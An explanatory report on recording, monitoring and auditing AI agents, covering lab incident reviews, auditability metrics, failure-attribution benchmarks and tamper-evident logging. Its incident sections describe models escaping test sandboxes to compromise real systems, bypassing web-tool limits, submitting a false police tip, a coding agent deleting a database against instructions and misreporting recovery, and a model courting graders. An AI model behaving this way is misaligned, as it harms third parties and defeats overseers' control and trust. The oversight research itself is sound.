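Road transport offers better measurements because fleets have enough accidents to count. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) reports a field trial with vehicle fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands. The trial covered 840 vehicles, 270 of them with recorders, and 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years. Wouters and Bos estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20 percent on average.

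That is roughly 0.6 accidents per vehicle per year, so most of them must have been minor. The trial compared equipped vehicles with similar unequipped ones but did not randomly assign recorders to individual drivers. Companies that install recorders may also manage their drivers more closely in other ways, and drivers who know about a recorder may change which small scrapes they report. The estimate is good evidence that a recorder program can help, but weaker evidence for the size of the effect.

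It also can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of drivers knowing about it. If a driver brakes earlier because the manager might read the data, a fake recorder could work just as well until the drivers found out. *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations* (Hickman and Hanowski, 2011) comes closer to separating the two. At two American trucking companies, cameras first recorded for four weeks without feedback to the drivers. For the next 13 weeks, a light in the cab showed drivers when the camera had saved an event, and managers coached them using the videos. Safety-related events per mile driven fell by 37 percent at one company and 52 percent at the other.

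The drop probably came from the feedback and coaching rather than from recording alone, since the cameras were running in both periods. But the study had no control group, so some of the change could reflect the season or drivers growing used to the equipment. It also counted risky events such as hard braking, which are much more common than crashes.

In flight data monitoring, airline analysts similarly compare recordings from routine flights with set limits, such as those on speed or rate of descent during an approach, and look for patterns that call for a change in training or procedures. Programs commonly protect pilots from punishment for what the data reveal, deliberately weakening deterrence so that airlines can learn more.

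The effect of monitoring on accidents is very hard to measure. Suppose an airline operates 300,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights. It would expect three accidents in ten years, or one or two if monitoring halved the risk. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Over ten years the airline would also replace aircraft and revise its training, and either could change the accident rate. A fall in unstable approaches is much easier to demonstrate, but the airline would have to estimate separately how many accidents that prevents.

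### What Anthropic found in its logs, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review the logs of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic already had these logs but had not searched them for such incidents before. It found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

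*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts, the full records of test runs, that also involved internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

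Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each. Leveson warned in later work against collecting more safety data than anyone can use, and this archive would be a clear example without automated reading.

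The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, so they weren't a fair sample. Even if they had been, finding all four would be statistically compatible with a method that catches only about half of such incidents.

The transcripts were more useful for learning. They let Anthropic alter a saved run to make it clearer that the systems were real, then see what the model did next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions in the altered version, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This counts against the idea that the model had simply been fooled by a misleading test. Hager had to rely on an operator's memory and practice at typing quickly to run a comparable experiment on the Therac-25.

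According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time before July, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Log review led the company to add a preventive control, but only after real systems had been compromised. The control is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

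In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

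On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

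The website's filter had marked the tip as spam, so the website never forwarded it to the police. This prevented most of the possible harm long before anyone at Anthropic raised the matter. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent 81 days on a false lead. The police later learned from Anthropic's notice what to look for, and the website's tip records let them confirm what had happened to the submission without relying on Anthropic's account.

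Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. The second measure is easier to assess, because a model without live web access can't submit a form to the police, regardless of its training.

### How quickly an operator can stop an agent

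OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a research job. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they leave out the time it takes to notice the problem and decide that it is real. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes an earlier OpenAI rule that gives staff 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm before the flagged process stops. If both limits applied to the same job, it could run for a little over half an hour after the alert. An agent that deletes a database in 30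 seconds would finish before the 35 seconds were up, even if someone gave the order the moment it started.

Still, half an hour is much shorter than the delays at Anthropic. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days, which is about 200,000 times OpenAI's halt time. For incidents like that one, reading the logs on the same day would make a large difference, while halving the halt time would make almost none. OpenAI has been moving in that direction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

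The 30-minute rule also means that the process stops when nobody reaches a decision, but it doesn't help when staff make the wrong one. In Anthropic's training program, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and models kept training in those environments longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

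### Repairing the damage

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

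Recovery was possible because a copy of the data had been saved. The conversation log showed that the agent had acted against Lemkin's instruction, which helped settle who was at fault, but the log could not have restored the database. Anyone who trusted the agent's own account of the damage might have given up on data that was still recoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, which would keep a similar mistake from reaching customers' data.

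Anthropic made a comparable repair before a model's release. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared, and changed the training environments. Staff found the problem in the model's written output, and the saved copy let them undo it instead of having to train the behavior out.

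### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes of cases like these into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell which were involved, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Existing incident reporting relies mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning and browsing history. The paper therefore recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and make it available to investigators on request.

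The activity log alone would not be enough to explain the false tip. It could establish that Claude submitted the form and when. The instructions contain a contextual factor, the assignment to perform tasks on random web pages. To examine a system factor, such as whether training had made the model too persistent, an investigator would need access to the model or its training records. The written reasoning might offer a clue, but not proof, on the cognitive question of whether Claude treated the form as an exercise or as a real message to the police.

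The Philadelphia police had only the tip itself. They could confirm from it that someone had submitted false information, but they could not know that the sender was a language model until its developer told them.

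## What a record must contain to show what happened

Whether a record is good enough depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, therefore divides an auditor's verdict into five parts: what action was taken, under what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. For each part, the paper gives a matching condition and two measures of how well a record meets it.

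| Condition | Auditor's question | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Record fidelity: share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that appear | Gap burden: total length of the missing phases |
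| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Policy decidability rate: share of rules an auditor can decide from the record | Detection latency: delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | Chain depth: average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed) | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

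Suppose an agent queries a customer database, and the log records the tool's name and the time but not the query or the data returned. The action coverage rate is 100 percent because the call appears in the log. If an auditor needs all four fields, record fidelity is 50 percent, and even that overstates the log's usefulness because record fidelity weights every field equally. A log with only the query and the data would also score 50 percent, but it would be far more useful to someone investigating a leak.

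In the email example, a policy check blocked the agent's first draft and a person approved the second. That run has six phases: the database query, the first attempt, the block, the rewrite, the approval and the sending. A log with only the query and the sent email covers two of the six, or 33 percent, even if it describes both perfectly. If each phase is one step long, the gap burden is four steps. Gap burden matters because a log that misses one phase in ten may be missing one step or a thousand.

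Calculating phase coverage, though, requires knowing how many phases there were. A tester who set up the run knows this, but an investigator usually doesn't. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that if the log contains no approval, either nobody gave one or nobody recorded it. They suggest that the software could write a marker at the start and end of each phase, but they leave the matter open.

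Chain depth is the number of links a record identifies in the chain of responsibility, counting back from the component that carried out an action toward the person who initiated it. The count stops at the first missing link. If the chain for a refund runs from the payment tool to the agent to the supervisor, a log that names the tool and the supervisor but not the agent has a chain depth of one.

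Under the paper's definition, a run is auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the deployer chooses. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing these thresholds, and they have not yet measured all five conditions on a single deployed system. Their evidence comes from three tools they developed themselves, which they list as a limitation.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

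Policy checkability applies to rules that a program can check, such as the shop's 200-dollar limit on unapproved refunds. An auditor who compares such a rule with a record will find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record does not contain enough information to decide.

Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about the third outcome. Let *F* be the set of fields that the rule requires, and let *R* be the set of all fields that the log preserves about the relevant steps. By their definition, an auditor can decide the rule only if

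*F* ⊆ *R*

If one field in *F* is missing from every relevant entry, the inclusion fails and the rule is undecidable. The condition does not depend on the number of entries, so logging more events of the same kind cannot make the rule decidable.

For the refund rule, *F* contains the amount and the approval. If a programmer drops the approval only from entry 4 of run 88, which records the payment, an auditor can still find it in entry 3 and match the two entries by order number. But if the log format has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the 450-dollar refund broke the rule. The same would be true of 10,000 large refunds logged in this format, even with exact amounts and times. If two of the shop's five rules depend on approvals, its policy decidability rate is 60 percent.

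The condition is slightly too strict. The definition makes the rule undecidable, but an auditor can clear a refund of 150 dollars from the amount alone, because it complies whether or not anybody approved it.

A list of required fields also doesn't guarantee that a record will show what happened. Suppose a run contains two large refunds and one approval that doesn't mention an order number. All the required fields are present, but nobody can tell from the record which refund the supervisor approved. The entries also need shared identifiers, such as approval number A-12, to link each approval to its refund.

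Rules that require judgment are a separate difficulty. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. Even if the log contains an email's full text, two auditors may disagree about whether the email breaks the rule.

### On whose authority

Investigators of the refund would want to know what the agent did, who authorized it and why the agent did it, and each question needs different evidence. The tool call's arguments and result, together with the payment service's own ledger, show fairly well what the agent did.

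A record can easily leave out who or what authorized an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorized the recipient or which company policy permitted the message. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has a verification standard that requires audit logs of security-critical actions to capture the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision, as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

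Recording who approved a result can require changes beyond the log itself. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that spent about 32 working hours installing Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language model applications. Its developers could then follow exactly what the software had done, but the log identified users only by organization, so it could not show which person had checked a result. To fix this, the company would have to change its login system as well as its logging, and might face privacy objections.

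A record that contains only a name and a time shows little about how someone supervised the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors but omit how people delegated work to the system, oversaw it and corrected misunderstandings. The paper calls this omission the interaction-trace gap and proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, the system's declared and actual roles, the points at which people exercised oversight, how they repaired errors, what the output relied on, and who owned the final decision.

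In run 88, entry 3 shows that the supervisor approved the refund after 7 minutes and 21 seconds, but not whether the supervisor looked at a photograph of the coffee machine or just clicked a button. If the supervisor approves every request within two seconds, the agent is effectively deciding, even if the shop's procedures describe it as an assistant.

The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The chat could establish what the chatbot had told the passenger, but an ordinary system log would not have shown who at the airline was supposed to make sure its answers matched the fare rules. Both are good examples of what ordinary records leave out, but they don't test whether investigators with the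 extra fields reach better findings. Some of the fields, such as the system's "actual role", also require someone to interpret events before recording them.

The authority for an action may also come from decisions made before the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail for the life of a model, with an open-source implementation in Python. The trail links technical events, such as training runs, evaluations and deployments, to the approvals, waivers and formal statements of the people responsible for them. Nian and colleagues note that the trail's event types include the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but not tool calls, retries or delegation between agents.

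The shop could use both kinds of trail. Suppose a model update made the agent more willing to recommend refunds. The only information about the update in the history of run 88 is the new version number, while the model's trail would show who approved the update and which tests it had passed. The software version field in entry 4 connects the two trails.

### Why the agent did it

Some recorders also save the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that this text is not a reliable account of what caused the action, although it often reads like an explanation. In a common design, researchers add a hint to a question, confirm that the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Models often gave a plausible argument that left out the hint.

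Written reasoning is still useful as a lead. If the refund agent writes that a note in its memory gives standing permission for damage refunds, an investigator knows to check that note. But the note may have influenced the payment even if the agent doesn't mention it.

The rest of the log has a similar limit. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. It asks researchers to run an experiment before claiming that an agent failed because of something in its history. For the memory note, an investigator would restore the agent to the moment before the payment, remove the note, let the agent continue, and compare the result with runs in which the note stayed. Since agents vary from run to run, the investigator would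 need to repeat each version several times.

Such experiments have found causes that a reader would easily miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe one in which researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it word for word as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented this way. A log that records the words an agent received but not their apparent source would therefore omit something that affects the agent's behavior.

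The experiment also depends on restoring the agent's situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The saved copies had the same cryptographic fingerprints as the originals, but the restored runs diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The copies lacked the current position in the program's sequence of random numbers. With that position restored, all 24 matched. The final outcome was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

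### Finding the step where a run failed

Most attempts at automated diagnosis rely on reading the record of a failed run. In failure attribution, a judge, usually a language model, reads the record and names the agent or step responsible. Researchers then compare its answer with a label.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a record's contents matter by giving a judge different versions of the same records. The records came from their benchmark, TraceElephant, which contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each run, experts labeled the component responsible and the decisive step.

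| What the judge could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs each component received | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Recording agents' inputs made the largest difference to finding the step that caused a failure, so logs that keep only agents' outputs are less useful. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21 percent of the 184 cases in an earlier benchmark, Who&When, from such logs. But even with the full record and the correct answer to each task, the judge found the right step in only about three runs out of ten. Without the answer, which an investigator may also lack, it found the right step in 26 percent of runs.

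Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, tried to help the judge by turning tool specifications and company policies into explicit checks. For example, when an agent reports that a shop offers 11 T-shirts, AgentRx recounts them from the tool's response. The judge receives a list of failed checks with the evidence for each. Three annotators spent a total of 62.5 hours labeling 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task, marking the first step from which each run could not recover.

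| Source of the runs | Failed runs | Median steps | Right step, judge alone | Right step, best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail service) | 39 | 36 | 30% | 43% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 3 | 80% | 83% |
| Magentic-One (web and files) | 44 | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 52% | 62% |

The 83 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a typical Flash run has only three steps and a random guess would be right about a third of the time. Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested their own tool on their own benchmark. They report an average improvement of 75 percent over an earlier method, but the average relative improvement over the same judge without the checks is about 19 percent across the four groups, even with the best setting for each group.

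A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids the need for annotators by replaying successful runs up to a chosen step and then injecting an error, so the step where each of its 12,326 failures began is known. But the injected errors left traces in the text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that a simple word-based classifier that read each step alone could pick the faulty one in 95 to 100 percent of runs from two of the agent systems. A high score on such runs therefore doesn't show that a judge understood the failure.

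Xu and Gao also tested three general-purpose language models on 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. The models identified the right step in 56 to 59 percent of runs, but in only 11 to 15 percent when Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning. Many of the injected errors were false statements within that reasoning, such as a claim to have found a book that was still missing, so removing the reasoning would have removed much of the error itself. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models relied on the agent's reasoning, which investigators should distrust, to find errors elsewhere in the record.

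The most demanding test comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, who checked judges' answers by running the agent again. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored various steps and let the agent continue from each one several times, for a total of 15,576 continuations. The share that succeeded gives an estimate of *V*ₜ, the agent's chance of success after step *t*. The loss at that step is

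Δₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ

In a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success. If an agent normally solves a task 60 percent of the time, and its chance falls from 50 to 5 percent at step 12, that step accounts for 0.45/0.60, or 75 percent, of the loss. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the decisive step.

Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave 188 answers about these runs, and seven of the answers named the decisive step. The researchers directly tested 95 of the steps that the models had blamed, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. GPT-6 Astra also reported mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator did better on the successful runs, flagging one of the ten. But when the researchers tested ten steps that the annotator had blamed, the chance of success did not fall at five of them.

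The judges may still have been right about the mistakes. *V* reflects what the same agent usually does. If the agent misreads a certain file at step 12 in every run, its chance of success is already low at step 11, so step 12 shows no loss even though a judge who blames it has found a real fault. The estimates are also imprecise, since Shen and colleagues confirmed both ends of the largest loss with at least 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. Even so, the measurements seem to be a better guide to where to intervene. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from them raised its expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent, whereas restarting at the step a judge blamed brought no improvement.

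Judges do better when they can run code and when the question is broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, which lets a judge run code and tests in an isolated environment before categorizing a software failure. Its best version scored 0.833 for agreement with human labels, compared with 0.929 between people, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers again tested their own system. The result suggests that automated diagnosis may already be good enough to sort failures for a person to review, but the evidence on identifying exact steps is much too weak to settle who was to blame.

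### When only the text is left

Sometimes an investigator has no log to read, for example when someone has pasted a report written by several agents into an email without the agents' names or order. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding this information in the wording, a method called implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its model's probabilities for the next word. An auditor with a register of the keys scores successive stretches of text against each key and looks for places where the best match changes.

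The method assigned 82 to 87 percent of the words and word fragments to the right agent in texts by four to six agents. Two language models that guessed from the text alone assigned less than a third correctly.

A second experiment tested whether this helps with diagnosis, using transcripts from Who&When. The researchers deleted the agents' names and asked a judge, under three reading procedures, which agent had caused the failure.

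| Reading procedure | Names intact, no tracing | Names deleted, no tracing | Names deleted, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeatedly halving the transcript | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

Without tracing, deleting one field, the names, made it almost impossible for the judge to identify the agent. Even with tracing, accuracy fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, about half the judge's accuracy with the names. Tracing helped less with identifying the step, which the judge got right in at most 15 percent of the transcripts without names.

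Nian, Cao and colleagues tested their own method under favorable conditions. The method requires every agent to cooperate while it writes and a trusted party to keep the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and no one in the experiments tried to remove or forge it.

The method also works better for reports than for actions. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a signal in a model's choice of words is largely lost when software converts a decision into a structured tool call. For example, the payment in run 88 consists of an amount, a card and an order number, and the agent could not reword any of them to carry a signature.

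## Whether a record can be trusted: tampering and missing entries

An investigator who reads the history of run 88 usually assumes that nobody has changed its five entries and that none are missing. Cryptography can provide good evidence that entries are unchanged but very little that the record is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof," which asserts both, among six claims that operators commonly make about their agents.

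### Integrity, completeness and coverage

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the recorder wrote them. It has completeness if every event that reached the recorder still has an entry. It has coverage if every action passed through the recorder. Many writers use "completeness" for both of the last two, because an auditor who wants to know about every refund, for example, needs both. But the two fail for different reasons, and any of the three properties can fail while the others hold.

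| Property that fails | What happened | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Somebody changes the amount in entry 4 from 450 dollars to 150 | All five entries are present, and every action passed the recorder |
| Completeness | The disk fills up and the recorder loses entry 4 | The other four entries are unaltered, and every action passed the recorder |
| Coverage | A second refund goes through an old payment interface that nobody connected to the recorder | The five entries are unaltered, and none of them is missing |

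Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outside addresses. The agent's log for March is signed and passes every cryptographic check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the question open until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

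### The hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

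Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value. A verifier checks the log by recomputing every fingerprint from the beginning and comparing the results with the stored ones.

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy rule shows the same structure. To get each new fingerprint, the rule multiplies the previous one by 7, adds the refund amount, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The log contains refunds of $150, $450 and $80, and the starting fingerprint is 0.

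| Version of the log | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 dollars, fingerprint 49 | 450 dollars, fingerprint 86 | 80 dollars, fingerprint 76 | Passes |
| Entry 2 changed | 150 dollars, fingerprint 49 | 150 dollars, fingerprint 86 | 80 dollars, fingerprint 76 | Fails, because entry 2 should now give 89 |
| Entry 3 deleted | 150 dollars, fingerprint 49 | 450 dollars, fingerprint 86 | | Passes |
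| Entry 2 changed and the chain recomputed | 150 dollars, fingerprint 49 | 150 dollars, fingerprint 89 | 80 dollars, fingerprint 97 | Passes |

(The toy rule would be useless in practice, since a refund of 551 dollars gives the same fingerprint as one of 450.)

Deleting entry 2 would also fail the check, because the fingerprint of entry 3 depends on it. But no later fingerprint depends on entry 3, so deleting that entry leaves no trace. Security researchers call this loss of the newest entries truncation. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, explains that any opening stretch of a valid chain is also valid, so a truncated log looks like one that was always shorter. A crash can also destroy the newest entries without an attacker, and *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which reports fault-injection tests on a running system, notes that the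 chain still verifies afterwards.

The last row of the table shows a separate weakness. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can change an entry and recompute everything after it. A bare hash chain therefore protects against accidental damage and against people who can change only part of the file.

Numbering the entries reveals gaps in the middle of a record but not entries missing from the end. In the draft logging standard *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) asks for each session to end with a closing record that contains the number of entries and a fingerprint of the whole session. A session without one is suspicious, but an agent that crashes also leaves no closing record. The draft also requires verifiers to flag broken chains as tampered with, even though it lists crashes and storage faults among the possible causes.

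A company may also be legally required to delete personal data from a log, and the deletion breaks an ordinary chain. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a placeholder that keeps the old fingerprint, and verifiers then accept the mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a cleaner solution. Its chain covers fingerprints of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content without breaking the chain. The system also logs the erasure.

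### Signatures and changing keys

A digital signature makes it harder to rebuild a chain. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger who changes the refund to 150 dollars then needs the secret key as well as access to the file. But if the key is on the same machine as the log, an intruder who takes over the machine gets both.

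In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee studied how to protect older log entries when an intruder steals the current key. They defined a property called forward integrity, which means that the intruder still can't forge entries from before the break-in.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a practical method. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key. After each entry, the logging machine computes an authentication code from the current key and the hash chain. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old one:

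*A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ)

An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only the key for entry 5. Hash functions are impractical to reverse, so the intruder can't recover the key for entry 4. The trusted machine kept the first key, so it can calculate the others and check the log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder takes over the logging machine, no security measure can make its new entries trustworthy, because the intruder decides what it writes. They add that cryptography can reveal deletions but not prevent them, and can reveal them only once the logging machine contacts the trusted machine. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

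The abstract of the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), states that an attacker cannot modify or destroy earlier entries undetected. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), found that this did not hold for truncation, the deletion of a log's newest entries. While a log is still open, the trusted machine doesn't know how many entries to expect. An intruder also has the most reason to remove the newest ones. Their solution combines the signature of each new entry into one signature for the whole log and erases the individual signatures. An intruder can't turn the combined signature for five entries into a valid one for four. However, an auditor must process the entire log to check a single entry.

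### Merkle trees and outside anchors

These methods assume that the logging machine can be trusted until somebody breaks into it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead treats the party that keeps the log as untrusted from the start. This seems to suit agents better, because their operator may itself be under investigation.

Their design builds on the Merkle tree, which Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains with four records. The logger hashes each record into a fingerprint, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the two results into a single fingerprint called the tree head. Changing any record changes the tree head.

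The tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the others. To check record 3, the auditor needs that record, the fingerprint of record 4, the joint fingerprint of records 1 and 2, and the signed head. The auditor then hashes upward from record 3 and checks whether the result matches the head. For a log of 80 million events, the path to the top has about 27 steps. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes to prove that an event was in such a log, whereas a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

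The logger also signs a new head as the log grows, and each signed head serves as a checkpoint. An auditor who holds yesterday's checkpoint can demand proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. A logger that has removed or rewritten any of them can't produce the proof. But the logger could still show one history to the auditor and another to a customer, so the two have to compare checkpoints. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", Crosby and Wallach write. If an entry is certain never to be checked, the logger can change it without risk of detection.

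A simpler arrangement is to deposit the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with an outside party, which engineers call anchoring. In the toy example, an outsider who holds "three entries, 76" would catch both altered logs that passed, because the truncated log ends with 86 after two entries and the rebuilt one ends with 97. The log's contents stay private because only the fingerprint and the entry count leave the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) mentions several possible anchors, including trusted timestamp services and OpenTimestamps, which links fingerprints to a blockchain. It also points out that an auditor still has to trust the operator if the append-only log sits inside the operator's own systems.

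Anchoring protects only entries written before the latest deposit, and someone has to set it up. The released version of BioFirewall accepts a fingerprint and count from an independent source but doesn't run an independent store itself, and one administrator controls both its log and its verifier.

| Protection | An entry altered | Newest entries removed | Chain rebuilt | Action never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
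| Hash chain | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Chain with signatures | Detected | Missed | Detected, unless the forger has the key | Missed |
| Chain with changing keys | Detected for entries from before the break-in | Missed while the log is open | Detected for entries from before the break-in | Missed |
| Merkle tree with signed checkpoints | Detected | Detected up to the last checkpoint an auditor holds | Detected up to the last checkpoint an auditor holds | Missed |
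| Latest fingerprint and count held outside | Detected | Detected up to the last deposit | Detected up to the last deposit | Missed |

A digitally signed log, the top level on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale, can therefore still lack the one entry that matters.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these techniques in a recorder for agents. Each entry has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one lets an investigator see whether the software changed the call before running it. The recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly because some model providers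 may prohibit customers from logging it.

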